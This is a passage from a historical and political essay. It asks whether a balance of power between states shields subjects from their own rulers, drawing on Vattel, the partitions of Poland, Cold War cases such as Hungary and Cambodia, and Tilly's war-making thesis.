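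In his book on the law of nations (1749), the German philosopher Christian Wolff treated states as free persons in a state of nature, none of which may direct another. Wolff held that if a ruler burdens his subjects too heavily, a foreign ruler may plead for them but may not use force. Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist and diplomat, turned Wolff's system into a readable handbook, *The Law of Nations* (1758), which governments consulted for generations. Vattel agreed that harsh taxes and severity were a matter for the nation concerned, and he condemned the Spaniards for putting the Inca ruler Atahualpa on trial.

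Vattel nonetheless allowed exceptions. When a prince breaks the fundamental laws, or his tyranny becomes so unbearable that the nation rises against him, any foreign power may help the people if they ask. His model was William of Orange's expedition to England in 1688. Once a civil war has split a country into two parties, outsiders may support the one they think is in the right. He also compared rulers who make themselves the scourge of humanity to wild beasts, whom any brave man may destroy.

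In most cases, then, a people had to revolt before outsiders could lawfully help them. A ruler who frightened his subjects into never revolting would have been safe from foreign interference, unless he counted as one of Vattel's monsters. Vattel did not say who should decide which rulers were monsters, and he gave outsiders a right to act but no duty to do so. Under the Empire's law, by contrast, a subject could complain without first taking up arms, and the court had to deal with his case.

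### Poland and Naples

The balance of power did not always protect even states. In the 1760s Russia and Prussia demanded equal rights for Orthodox and Protestant subjects of Catholic Poland, and in 1768 Catherine II of Russia became guarantor of those rights and of Poland's constitution. The constitution let a single deputy block legislation, which suited Poland's neighbours because it kept the country weak. When Russian victories over the Ottomans alarmed Austria, Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided war and kept the balance among themselves by each taking a share of Poland in 1772.

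Polish reformers adopted a constitution in 1791 that strengthened the government, gave townspeople political rights and placed the peasants under the protection of the law. Russia invaded, claiming to defend the old constitution, which it had guaranteed, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what remained of Poland. Foreign guarantees had given some religious minorities legal standing in Germany, but Russia used its guarantee in Poland to prevent reform and then to destroy the state. The German arrangement worked better partly because it had several guarantors who distrusted one another, and because courts could hear complaints without a foreign army intervening.

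After Napoleon's defeat, the victors restored a balance among the great powers, and some of them used their security to protect rulers from their own people. In July 1820 a revolt forced the king of Naples to accept a constitution. Austria, Prussia and Russia, meeting at Troppau in Silesia, declared that a state no longer belonged to the European alliance if revolution had changed its government in a way that threatened other states, and that they would bring it back by force if necessary. An Austrian army restored the king's absolute power in March 1821. Saint-Pierre had proposed this kind of protection for monarchs a century earlier. Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, rejected any general right to put down revolutions in other countries, but he did not try to stop the Austrians. In this case a strict rule of non-intervention would have been better for the king's subjects than for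 the king.

By then the imperial courts had disappeared along with the Empire. Napoleon had overturned the old balance, and in 1806 the German princes who joined his Confederation of the Rhine left the Empire with the full sovereignty that the common account dates to 1648. The Empire dissolved within days. The balance had done German subjects some good by helping to preserve the Empire, whose judges heard their cases. But their protection came from those judges and from neighbours willing and able to enforce a judgment, and it was most useful to people who could pay a lawyer and whose prince was weak. Hanover could march into Mecklenburg at little risk once the Russians had left, but no one could have marched into Prussia or Austria to enforce a judgment without starting a European war.

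## What the Cold War balance did for subjects

For more than forty years after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union led rival alliances, and neither could overpower the other. Few states lost their independence to a conqueror in that time. But tens of millions of people died under their own governments, most of them in peacetime.

### Deaths of states and deaths of subjects

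In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, even though there were only about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Half the countries on an 1816 map no longer exist, according to the summary of Fazal's *State Death* (2008), but such disappearances have been rare since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990 but soon lost it.

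Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) describes a marked decline in the use of force to change borders. About 80 per cent of wars over territory before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 per cent since then. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) corrects this picture with fuller data, showing that states largely stopped trying to conquer whole countries but kept trying to seize parts of them far more often than earlier scholars had recognised.

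The estimates for subjects are much less certain.

| Deaths of subjects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China, Great Leap famine, 1958–1962 | 16 million | 45 million |
| Soviet camps and colonies, 1946–1953 | 250,000 | about 1 million |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | 740,000 | 2.8 million |

The low figure for China comes from official death registrations, which missed many deaths. The demographer Ansley Coale corrected for this and estimated about 27 million. Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), which draws on party archives, gives at least 45 million, and Dikötter thinks some 2.5 million of them died from beatings or torture rather than hunger. Cormac Ó Gráda, an economic historian of famine, considers Dikötter's total too high because it is based on an implausibly low normal death rate.

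The Soviet camp administration recorded about 250,000 deaths from 1946 to 1953. Golfo Alexopoulos argues in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017) that such records leave out most deaths, because commandants released prisoners who were about to die. She estimates that at least six million died over the whole Stalin period, compared with about 1.6 million in the records. If the records missed the same share of deaths after the war, the post-war toll would be roughly one million, but nobody knows whether commandants released dying prisoners equally often in every year.

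Michael Vickery's estimate for Cambodia is among the lowest, and Patrick Heuveline's demographic reconstruction allows for the highest in the table. Ben Kiernan's figure of about 1.7 million deaths, a fifth of the population, is closer to what most historians accept.

Governments that no foreign army threatened to conquer could still preside over some of the century's largest death tolls. These numbers do not prove that subjects fared worse after 1945 than before. Stalin's worst famine and the Great Terror both happened in the 1930s, and wars of conquest, which later became rare, had also killed civilians.

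Rudolph Rummel, an American political scientist, tried to count all killing by governments, which he called democide. In *Death by Government* (1994) he put the total for 1900 to 1987 at about 170 million, more than four times his figure for deaths in battle. He later raised it to 262 million, partly because he had decided that Mao's government was responsible for the famine. Rummel collected published estimates, many of them Cold War guesses, instead of working in archives, and chose a value between the lowest and the highest. His total of 62 million for the Soviet Union includes about 39 million for the labour camps, which is more than six times even Alexopoulos's estimate. Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia and found that Rummel had relied on partisan sources and that his total did not fit the population data.

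Rummel's totals also include people murdered by foreign occupiers, such as Nazi Germany's victims in Poland, so they do not measure internal domination alone. He attributed democide to rulers who faced no domestic checks on their power.

### Kissinger on the Soviet Jews

On 1 March 1973 Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, asked President Nixon to press Moscow to let Jews emigrate. Soon afterwards a hidden recorder taped Nixon discussing her request with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. According to the tape, as quoted by JTA, a Jewish news agency, Kissinger said that Jewish emigration was not an objective of American foreign policy. If the Soviets put Jews into gas chambers, he added, "it is not an American concern. Maybe a humanitarian concern." Nixon replied, "We can't blow up the world because of it."

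If a balance of power does not address repression, one would expect the people managing it to talk as Kissinger and Nixon did. Kissinger did not think the treatment of Soviet subjects was part of the purpose of the contest with Moscow. Nixon gave a different reason for inaction, the danger of nuclear war, which would have applied even if he had cared a great deal about those subjects.

But their policy was less indifferent than the remark. The Nixon Library's *Resources for Soviet Jews* (2023) lists nineteen recorded conversations between May 1971 and May 1973. In *Putting the Nixon Tape in Context*, Kissinger apologised for mentioning gas chambers but defended the policy. He wrote that the administration had raised emigration privately in 1969, and that the number of Jews leaving rose from 700 a year to nearly 40,000 in 1972. In 2007, in the State Department's *The Opening to China*, he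 recalled telling the Soviet ambassador that the United States claimed no right to ask for emigration, but would treat it as a sign of whether the Soviet Union wanted better relations.

In 1972 the Soviet government imposed an exit tax on emigrants. Senator Henry Jackson responded with an amendment that would deny Communist countries normal trade terms unless they let people leave. Nixon feared that such public pressure would wreck his talks with Moscow. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting with Jewish leaders in April 1973, he objected that the amendment would make the Soviets "back down before the whole world". By then Moscow had stopped collecting the tax. Kissinger credits quiet diplomacy, but the Soviets also knew about Jackson's amendment, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

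Congress passed the amendment in 1974, and Kissinger points out that Jewish emigration fell to about a third of its earlier peak. He wrongly says it did not recover for twenty years. About 51,000 Jews left in 1979, with the amendment still in force. RealClearReligion's reply, *What Kissinger Missed About Jewish Emigration* (2010), also objects that he dismisses a 25-year campaign by Soviet Jews and their supporters as an ineffective irritant.

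So the claim of silence is too strong. The Soviet leaders let some people emigrate because they wanted trade and arms agreements from their rival. This helped the emigrants a great deal. But the much larger number who stayed gained no power over the government, and Moscow could block emigration again whenever relations soured, as it did in the early 1980s.

### Hungary in 1956

On 23 October 1956 a student demonstration in Budapest grew into a revolt against Hungary's Communist government. Imre Nagy, the new prime minister, promised free elections and announced on 1 November that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Three days later Soviet tanks entered Budapest in force. The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 fled the country. The government that the Soviets installed went on to execute more than 200 people, including Nagy.

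President Eisenhower's party had campaigned in 1952 on liberating Eastern Europe, and the American-funded station Radio Free Europe had encouraged the rebels. But on 26 October Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether Soviet leaders who feared losing their satellites might resort to extreme measures, even world war. The next day his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said publicly that the United States did not regard the satellites as potential military allies, and Eisenhower had American diplomats repeat this to Moscow. He later wrote that sending troops through neutral or hostile territory would have meant general war.

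This is fairly good evidence of shielding, because it records what a possible rescuer feared. It is not proof, because nobody has found an American plan to rescue Hungary that Eisenhower dropped for fear of the Soviet army. The United States had ruled out a war to free Eastern Europe in policy papers years earlier, though Soviet strength was a main reason for that too. A rescue also faced other obstacles, since Britain and France were busy attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Hungary has no coast.

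Hungarians might not have been grateful for a rescue, since much of the war would have been fought in Hungary. Their case also differs from that of people threatened only by their own rulers, because Hungary's rulers depended on a foreign army. Fazal notes that the Soviets replaced the government but claimed no territory. Hungary therefore remained a separate state, but neither the state nor its people could choose their own course.

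### Cambodia's seat at the United Nations

The Khmer Rouge, a Communist movement under Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 and renamed it Democratic Kampuchea. After repeated Khmer Rouge raids across the border, Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and installed a new government under Heng Samrin. The invasion ended the mass killing. China, Pol Pot's main ally, had failed to deter it, partly because Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union the month before. The rivalry between great powers thus helped a neighbour remove a murderous ruler, whatever Vietnam's motives, and then helped that ruler survive.

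In September 1979 two rival governments wanted Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, and a committee of nine states met to examine the credentials of Pol Pot's delegates. According to the UN General Assembly's *First report of the Credentials Committee* (1979), the American representative said that his country abhorred what the Khmer Rouge had done, but that "the conduct of a government towards its own nationals" was not the issue. Senegal's representative said that deciding whether a government was good or bad was not the committee's role. Pakistan's representative called the regime's acts deplorable but objected to overthrowing a lawful government by force. The committee accepted the credentials by six votes to three.

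The full Assembly agreed by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *4th Plenary Meeting* (1979), the majority included the United States, China, Britain, West Germany, Japan and all five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The Soviet bloc, Vietnam, Cuba and India voted against. West Germany's delegate argued that rejecting the credentials of a government under foreign attack would reward armed intervention. He added that the regime's crimes had not stopped the Assembly from accepting its delegates the year before. France abstained because it would endorse neither a regime accused of genocide nor one that had come to power through military aggression. Sweden said that no government was then in a position to represent the country.

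Strategy mattered as well as law. China and ASEAN wanted to contain Vietnam and its Soviet ally, and Washington had just established full relations with Beijing. In October the American ambassador there, Leonard Woodcock, explained the vote to Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's former ruler. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in China to the Department of State*, he said that Heng Samrin's government would have won the seat if the United States had abstained in the committee. The recorded vote does not support this claim, because an American abstention would have made the result five to three, and all three opponents were willing to leave the seat empty. India also wanted an empty seat, but the Assembly refused by 76 votes to 39 to consider its proposal first.

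Sihanouk did not want Heng Samrin's government in the seat either. But he told Woodcock that Cambodians regarded Pol Pot as a worse enemy than the Vietnamese, who at least let people live. He said that abstaining would have been less immoral.

Ieng Thirith, speaking for the Khmer Rouge after the vote, called it a powerful instrument in their struggle. She had every reason to exaggerate, and Chinese weapons sent through Thailand surely helped the movement more on the battlefield. Still, the seat gave the movement an official voice and made it harder to exclude from any settlement. The delegation kept the seat in 1980 by 74 votes to 35, with 32 abstentions (The Christian Science Monitor, *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN*, 1980). From 1982 the Khmer Rouge shared the seat with Sihanouk and another non-Communist group, and Khmer Rouge soldiers fought on well into the 1990s.

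Many governments cared more about the invasion than about Pol Pot. *The situation in Kampuchea* (1979), a resolution the Assembly passed in November 1979 by 91 votes to 21, called for foreign troops to leave Cambodia. Austria, which had abstained in the vote on credentials, voted for it. The balance did strengthen a tyrant in this case, but he had already lost control of most of his subjects.

### Why conquest declined

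A balance of power cannot fully explain the fall in conquest, since Europe's great powers roughly balanced one another for most of the nineteenth century and states still disappeared regularly. Fazal finds that states lying between rivals were especially likely to disappear, as Poland had. The conquest of whole states also did not become common again when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States without an equal.

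Nuclear weapons are a much better explanation of why the superpowers did not fight each other than of why countries without powerful friends were safe from their neighbours. Whether to credit the weapons or the balance is also partly a matter of wording, because by the 1950s the balance consisted largely of nuclear weapons.

Fazal gives most of the credit to a norm against taking territory by force, which governments wrote into the UN Charter and the founding documents of regional organisations. She says the governments adopting it were mostly trying to prevent wars, and that the United States promoted it when it was much stronger than its allies. She also lists as causes nuclear weapons, the bipolar balance and growing trade, which let countries buy what they might once have seized. Trade can hardly have protected countries that traded little, though. Zacher also thought several causes coincided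 and that different groups of states had different reasons.

*Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a peer-reviewed study of two centuries of treaties, offers some support for the norm. It finds that general guarantees of territory reduced conflict, mainly because other states that had accepted the norm applied pressure. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) thinks such a norm cannot adequately explain the change, because peace treaties and declarations of war have declined too.

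The Cold War balance probably protected some states, especially allies of a superpower, but the evidence does not support crediting it with the whole decline. The same secure borders may have let some rulers of weak states neglect their people.

### If there had been no balance

The period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, is the closest thing to a test of whether subjects would have fared better without a balance. The American monopoly freed no one in the Soviet Union, where Stalin's camps kept filling, and in 1948 Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia.

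The test is imperfect because the nuclear monopoly did not give the United States unlimited power. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people but would not force a surrender or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' hold on their population. By that estimate, the attack would have killed more Soviet subjects than died in the camps after the war, even on the high figure, and would have left the survivors under the same government.

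By 1961 a war would have been far worse. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, later reported an estimate by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that carrying out their war plan would kill at least 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China.

Conquest can free people, as it did in West Germany and Japan, which gained constitutional government after total defeat in 1945, though only with terrible suffering. East Germans, however, exchanged one dictatorship for another. Without a balance of power, Stalin might also have had no equal. The American alliance did nothing for the people he already ruled, but it greatly benefited West Germans and many others by keeping them from becoming his subjects.

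### Helsinki and 1989

The best counter-evidence is the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement that the balance made possible. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the borders of post-war Europe, which neither side could change without risking war. In return, Western governments asked for commitments on human rights. Thirty-five states, including both superpowers, signed the Act on 1 August 1975. Its sixth principle forbids signatories to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and its seventh commits them to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

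Soviet officials cited the Helsinki Final Act's sixth principle, non-intervention in internal affairs, to reject foreign criticism, while dissidents cited the seventh, respect for human rights. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of abuses and sent it to the other signatories. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and in January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 appealed to the same promises. The Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings, at which Western diplomats could raise individual cases without threatening force.

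Helsinki did little to protect the people who relied on it. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. When the Moscow group disbanded in 1982, only three of its members were still free. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the agreement nonetheless gave opposition movements a common cause and foreign allies, and helped bring about the changes of the late 1980s. The groups outlasted the arrests in several countries, but it is hard to separate their contribution from the effects of economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

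In 1989 the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell without any foreign conquest. In June, Poles voted against theirs and a huge crowd in Budapest attended Nagy's reburial. The Berlin Wall opened in November. Romania was the only country where many people died, about a thousand. Both alliances still existed and both superpowers still had their missiles, so a balance of power does not make tyrannies permanent.

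Eastern Europe's rulers had relied on the Soviet army in 1956 and again in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Gorbachev would no longer send it. Without that army, most could not or would not fight their own people. Kissinger attributes the later collapse of the Soviet Union to imperial overstretch, bad economic management and American resistance. If he is right, rivalry eventually helped to free Soviet subjects by wearing down their government, but most of Stalin's victims did not live to see it. China's leaders did not depend on a foreign army. In June 1989 their soldiers killed hundreds of people in Beijing, perhaps many more, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

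## How rivalry between states can restrain rulers at home

Foreign governments rarely act for the sake of another ruler's subjects, but they may help them without meaning to. A ruler with rivals needs soldiers and money, does not want to lose skilled people to other countries, and must not fall far behind. If treating his subjects well helps him with any of this, competition between states restrains him. This is the strongest objection to treating external security and internal domination as separate matters, and a good deal of European history seems to support it.

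### Soldiers and taxes

Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares early European governments to protection rackets, in which a gangster charges people for safety from a danger he largely creates. To beat his rivals, a lord took men, food and money from the population he controlled. This required him to disarm local magnates and set up tax offices, police and courts. Where people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what the rulers could do later. Resistance achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined in. Tilly thinks the gentry's mobilisation against Charles I changed English politics far more than any of the revolts under the Tudors.

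Lenders also had some power over rulers. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. A later government failed to pay what it owed on such loans, which helped turn well-off Parisians against the crown in the Fronde, the French revolts of the mid-seventeenth century.

Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", but his paper *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* works through a case. In 1792 revolutionary France gave the vote to wage-earning men without property, largely on the ground that men who might have to die for a government should help to elect it. The following April the village of Seysses, near Toulouse, was due to choose its recruits for the war. The day before, an armed crowd gathered in the street and shouted that people should kill the "patriots", the revolution's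 supporters, because the government was exposing citizens to the risk of death. The authorities sent at least two hundred National Guards to search for weapons and arrest the ringleaders, and billed the villagers for it.

Such bargaining could take generations. After 1799 the French state built a police system that covered the whole country. All men regained the vote for good only in 1848, and women, who were not conscripted, could not vote until the 1940s.

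Subjects also got different things from the bargain. Tilly scores states from 0 to 1 on how broad citizenship is, how equal it is, how far the government must consult citizens, and how well they are protected from arbitrary state action. A populist dictatorship could score 1 for breadth and equality and 0 for consultation and protection. Tilly points out that Mussolini, Hitler, Franco and Salazar all emphasized citizenship. Mass conscription has its greatest effect on the breadth of citizenship. The subjects of a cruel ruler most need consultation and protection, which depend on other things, including civilian control of the army and a state funded by domestic taxes rather than, for example, export revenue.

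Other scholars doubt that war drove the process at all. Hui's *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking* reports Hendrik Spruyt's objection that the ability to wage war was itself a result of economic change and the political coalitions it produced. If so, towns and merchants may have won their rights because they were rich, and war only gave them the opportunity.

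The best measurements concern taxes on the wealthy. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that when a state drafts a large part of its population, people demand that the rich pay more so that the burden of the war falls more fairly. *Taxation as Compensation*, a review in the New Rambler Review of a later book by the same two political scientists, gives figures for the First World War. Between 1913 and 1920, the top rate of income tax rose from 4 to 63 per cent in the advanced economies that mobilised, and from 10 to 17 per cent in those that did not. The rise was 52 percentage points larger in the economies that mobilised.

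Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, made a similar comparison for inheritance taxes over nearly two centuries. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that wider suffrage did. Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), finds that mass mobilisation wars, in which more than 2 per cent of the population served, made income taxes more progressive even after the wars ended. But Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, conclude that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where the rich lack the resources to prevent it. The rich expect the war to damage their property and so want lower taxes.

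This work shows that states which need many soldiers tend to pay for them, but not that soldiers gain control over their rulers. A government can tax the rich heavily and still jail people at will. Many of the countries compared also had elected parliaments before the First World War, where people could make demands. A paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni deals more directly with how rulers treat their subjects in general. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), they argue that once states began to replace mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century, elites provided public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept fighting. Elites also tried to make the population more uniform, which disadvantaged speakers of minority languages.

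Rulers bargain in this way only when they need large numbers of people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to find out when they did. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, so one numbering millions would soon have starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. The paper finds no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. It attributes the growth to railways more confidently than it attributes the decline to missiles. If both explanations are right, ordinary men were worth bargaining with as soldiers for little more than a century. A ruler who could replace taxpayers as well as soldiers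 with machines would need his subjects even less.

### People who can leave

Eighteenth-century writers noticed that wealth and talent could cross borders. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that medieval kings had plundered Jewish merchants until the merchants invented the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another city. Kings found it hard to seize wealth that could be moved this way, and Montesquieu thought this had forced princes to govern more wisely than they would have chosen to. Historians doubt that Jews invented these bills, but his reasoning does not depend on it. Hume had argued a few years earlier, in an essay on the rise of the arts and sciences, that learning does best among neighbouring independent states linked by trade, because dividing a region into small states limits both power and intellectual authority.

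The strength of this protection depends on the cost of leaving. Tilly describes a model by the economic historian Frederic Lane in which a prince spends 50 million pounds defending his territory and keeping order, collects 75 million in taxes, and keeps the remaining 25 million as tribute. One merchant pays him 10 pounds, while foreign merchants pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets. If moving abroad would cost the merchant 3 pounds a year, his prince can charge him up to 18 pounds before he has a reason to leave. A farmer who would lose his land by leaving, at a cost of 40 pounds a year, will put up with a charge of up to 55, so competition between princes gives him some protection, but much less than it gives the merchant.

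E. L. Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that competition among Europe's many states kept any one ruler from halting economic development across the whole continent, as an emperor might have done. Walter Scheidel concludes in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's later prosperity depended on no empire reuniting it after Rome. Inventors and adventurers could try one court after another, as Columbus did when Portugal turned him down and Spain later backed him. But Jones and Scheidel are mainly explaining economic growth, and Europe's economy grew for a long time while most Europeans had no say over their rulers.

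When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, he also forbade ordinary believers to leave, but perhaps 150,000 or more escaped, many of them to the Dutch Republic, England and Brandenburg, which were willing to take them. Vauban, the king's chief military engineer, warned in 1689 that France had lost up to 9,000 sailors and 12,000 seasoned soldiers as a result, and urged the government to restore toleration, but Louis refused. Those who escaped found refuge because Europe was divided into separate states, and some of them fought against Louis. The several hundred thousand who stayed had no legal recognition until 1787.

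A ruler may even be glad to see people go. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail for Florida, including many who might have made trouble for him at home. When departures hurt a ruler, he can try to stop them, as East Germany did by building the Berlin Wall in 1961 after nearly three million people had left.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects to a single world state because people could not "vote with their feet" against it. That is a good reason to want more than one state, but refugees do not need their host to be as strong as the state they fled. Switzerland, for example, has sheltered many. A balance of power helps refugees only if it keeps countries like Switzerland independent.

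### What people learn from other countries

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how a regime that tries to control nearly everything its people do might last indefinitely. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), he identifies succession as its main difficulty, because the regime survives only if the next leaders believe in it. He argues that while freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which tends to demoralise them, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, draws on his argument and adds that a worldwide totalitarian government would have no rival that might overthrow it.

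Alexander Yakovlev's career fits Caplan's account well. He spent a year at Columbia University in the 1950s and a decade as Soviet ambassador to Canada, and then became a leading architect of Gorbachev's reforms. China's experience fits it less well. Deng Xiaoping toured Japanese factories in 1978 and went on to open his country's economy, but he also sent the army into Beijing in 1989. He seems to have learned from richer countries how to make China strong without wanting their elections.

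A ruler can also come under pressure when his subjects see people in a neighbouring state treated better. In 1946 the Communist authorities in North Korea took land from landlords and gave it to peasants. South Korea's government was fiercely anti-Communist, but it carried out its own land reform in 1950, partly to keep its tenant farmers from envying the North. Southern farmers gained from the rivalry, even though the North became one of the most oppressive states in the world.

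News from abroad changes little unless people can act on it. Many East Germans watched West German television for decades, but they got rid of their government only once the Soviet army would no longer defend it.

There also has to be a better society for people to see, and none of Orwell's three evenly matched tyrannies was one. Caplan's argument therefore depends more on differences between regimes than on an even spread of strength among states. One dominant free country and a dozen weak despotisms would offer people a clearer alternative than several equal despotisms. An even spread helps if it stops a despotism from conquering the free countries.

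### When misrule costs a ruler strength

In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's government dismissed more than 30,000 army officers and shot many of the most senior. As war came closer, and especially after the Red Army's poor showing against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, it took back thousands of the dismissed officers. Stalin needed people who knew how to run an army; he had not become more merciful. Konstantin Rokossovsky, who had spent over two years in prison, went on to command some of the largest operations against Germany.

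Defeat has also led to broader reforms. Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, and the next year the Prussian king issued an edict to abolish serfdom. His ministers hoped that free men with a stake in the country would fight as the French had. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. The defeat was only one reason, since the tsar also feared peasant revolts.

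The earlier example, with its invented figures, can show when this kind of pressure would change a ruler's mind. The ruler gained 30 from repression. Suppose that he values his throne at 200 and that repression weakens his army. He has a reason to stop if repression raises his chance of being conquered by more than 15 percentage points (30 ÷ 200). Without allies, it might raise that chance from 20 to 40 per cent, an expected loss of 40, so he stops. With allies, it might raise the chance only from 2 to 5 per cent, an expected loss of 6, so he continues. The alliance makes repression safer for him because it protects him from conquest.

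Oppression may also make a state stronger. In the fourth century BC the Chinese state of Qin registered its households, held neighbours responsible for one another's crimes, and gave soldiers rank and land according to the number of enemy heads they took. By 221 BC it had conquered all its rivals. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), Victoria Hui argues that the rulers of the competing states had granted peasants land and access to justice in return for military service, and that these rights declined once Qin had united China. Her account is good evidence that competition between states can help subjects, but Qin won that competition with perhaps the harshest laws of any of the states.

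### Danger as a reason for harsher rule

The German historian Otto Hintze (1975) drew nearly the opposite lesson from European history in *Military organization and the organization of the state*, a translated lecture from 1906. He thought that continental rulers with dangerous land borders built standing armies and the bureaucracies to supply them, which led to absolute monarchy. England, protected by the sea, could manage with a navy and a militia, and its Parliament survived. The British historian John Seeley had proposed a similar rule, that a people has less liberty when its frontiers are under greater pressure.

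The history of Brandenburg-Prussia partly supports both sides. In 1653 its ruler, the elector Frederick William, needed money for an army, and his nobles granted him six years of funding. In return he confirmed their privileges, including a rule that made peasants in many places prove they were not serfs. He bargained, as Tilly would predict, but his concession to the nobles restricted the freedom of peasants, who had no part in the negotiations. When the grant ran out, he kept the army and used it to collect taxes without consent. Hieronymus Roth, who led the resistance in Königsberg, died in prison.

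Russian rulers made a similar trade. The law code of 1649 tied peasants permanently to the land, largely because the tsar's cavalrymen needed labour on their estates. But war does not explain all of eastern European serfdom. Poland's kings were too weak to build a large standing army, but Polish nobles, who profited from exporting grain, still made serfs of their peasants.

Some of the difference between England and Prussia may be due to what each state could tax. Tilly notes that England could draw on a large commercial economy with a fairly small tax administration, while Prussia tried to match the armies of bigger neighbours with few resources and so militarised much of ordinary life. Merchants can hide their money, lend it elsewhere or refuse to lend it, so a ruler who depends on them has to negotiate. But he can seize peasants' grain and conscript their sons by force, particularly if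 the law forbids them to move.

Twentieth-century rulers also used foreign danger to justify treating their subjects worse. In February 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. By then he was forcing peasants into collective farms, partly to get grain for the cities and for exports that would pay for industry, and the famine that followed killed more than five million people. Rivalry with stronger states made the repression harsher, and the repression may well have added to military strength, since the industry later helped to defeat Hitler.

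Even people who serve in the army may gain nothing. The Ottoman government drafted Armenian men when it entered the First World War. The war made soldiers valuable, but it also made the government see these soldiers as enemies. Early in 1915, after a heavy defeat by Russia, the government disarmed them and put them in labour battalions, where its forces killed most of them. It justified the deportation and mass murder of Armenian civilians by claiming that they would help the Russians.

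North Korea has survived beside a rival that grew much richer and freer. South Korea was very poor in the 1950s and probably no richer than the North until around the 1970s, but its central bank now puts its income per head at nearly thirty times the North's. It was under authoritarian rule until 1987 and has been a democracy since. The North plainly needs soldiers, since it keeps more than a million people under arms, but its conscripts serve for up to ten years and have won no say in how it is run. Only about 34,000 North Koreans have reached the South. Since 2020, North Korean law has allowed the death penalty for distributing large quantities of South Korean films and broadcasts. The ruling family stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people.

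North Korea's regime is under real pressure, and some outside information does get in, or the regime would hardly need laws against it. But it has relieved that pressure without treating its people better. China supplies it with food and fuel, partly to keep American troops off the Chinese border. Since 2006 the regime has also had nuclear weapons, which make up for some of the military weakness that its economic policies cause.

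### Rulers whose borders are safe

Tilly and Hintze both had in mind rulers who could lose their thrones to a neighbour. Since 1945 many rulers have had little reason to fear this. Robert Jackson's *Quasi-States* (1990) describes former colonies that other governments recognise as sovereign. These states have what he calls negative sovereignty, a legal right to be left alone, but lack positive sovereignty, the ability to govern effectively and provide for their citizens. In his view, earlier states usually had to show that they could rule and defend a territory before others accepted them, whereas many of these former colonies received independence before showing this and have kept it however badly their governments behaved.

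Tilly argued that European rulers had built their armies through long struggles with their own people and had accepted limits on their power along the way. Many newer states got their weapons and training from abroad, so their rulers made few such bargains. Where outsiders also guarantee a state's borders, he warned, the men who run its army have extraordinary power within the country.

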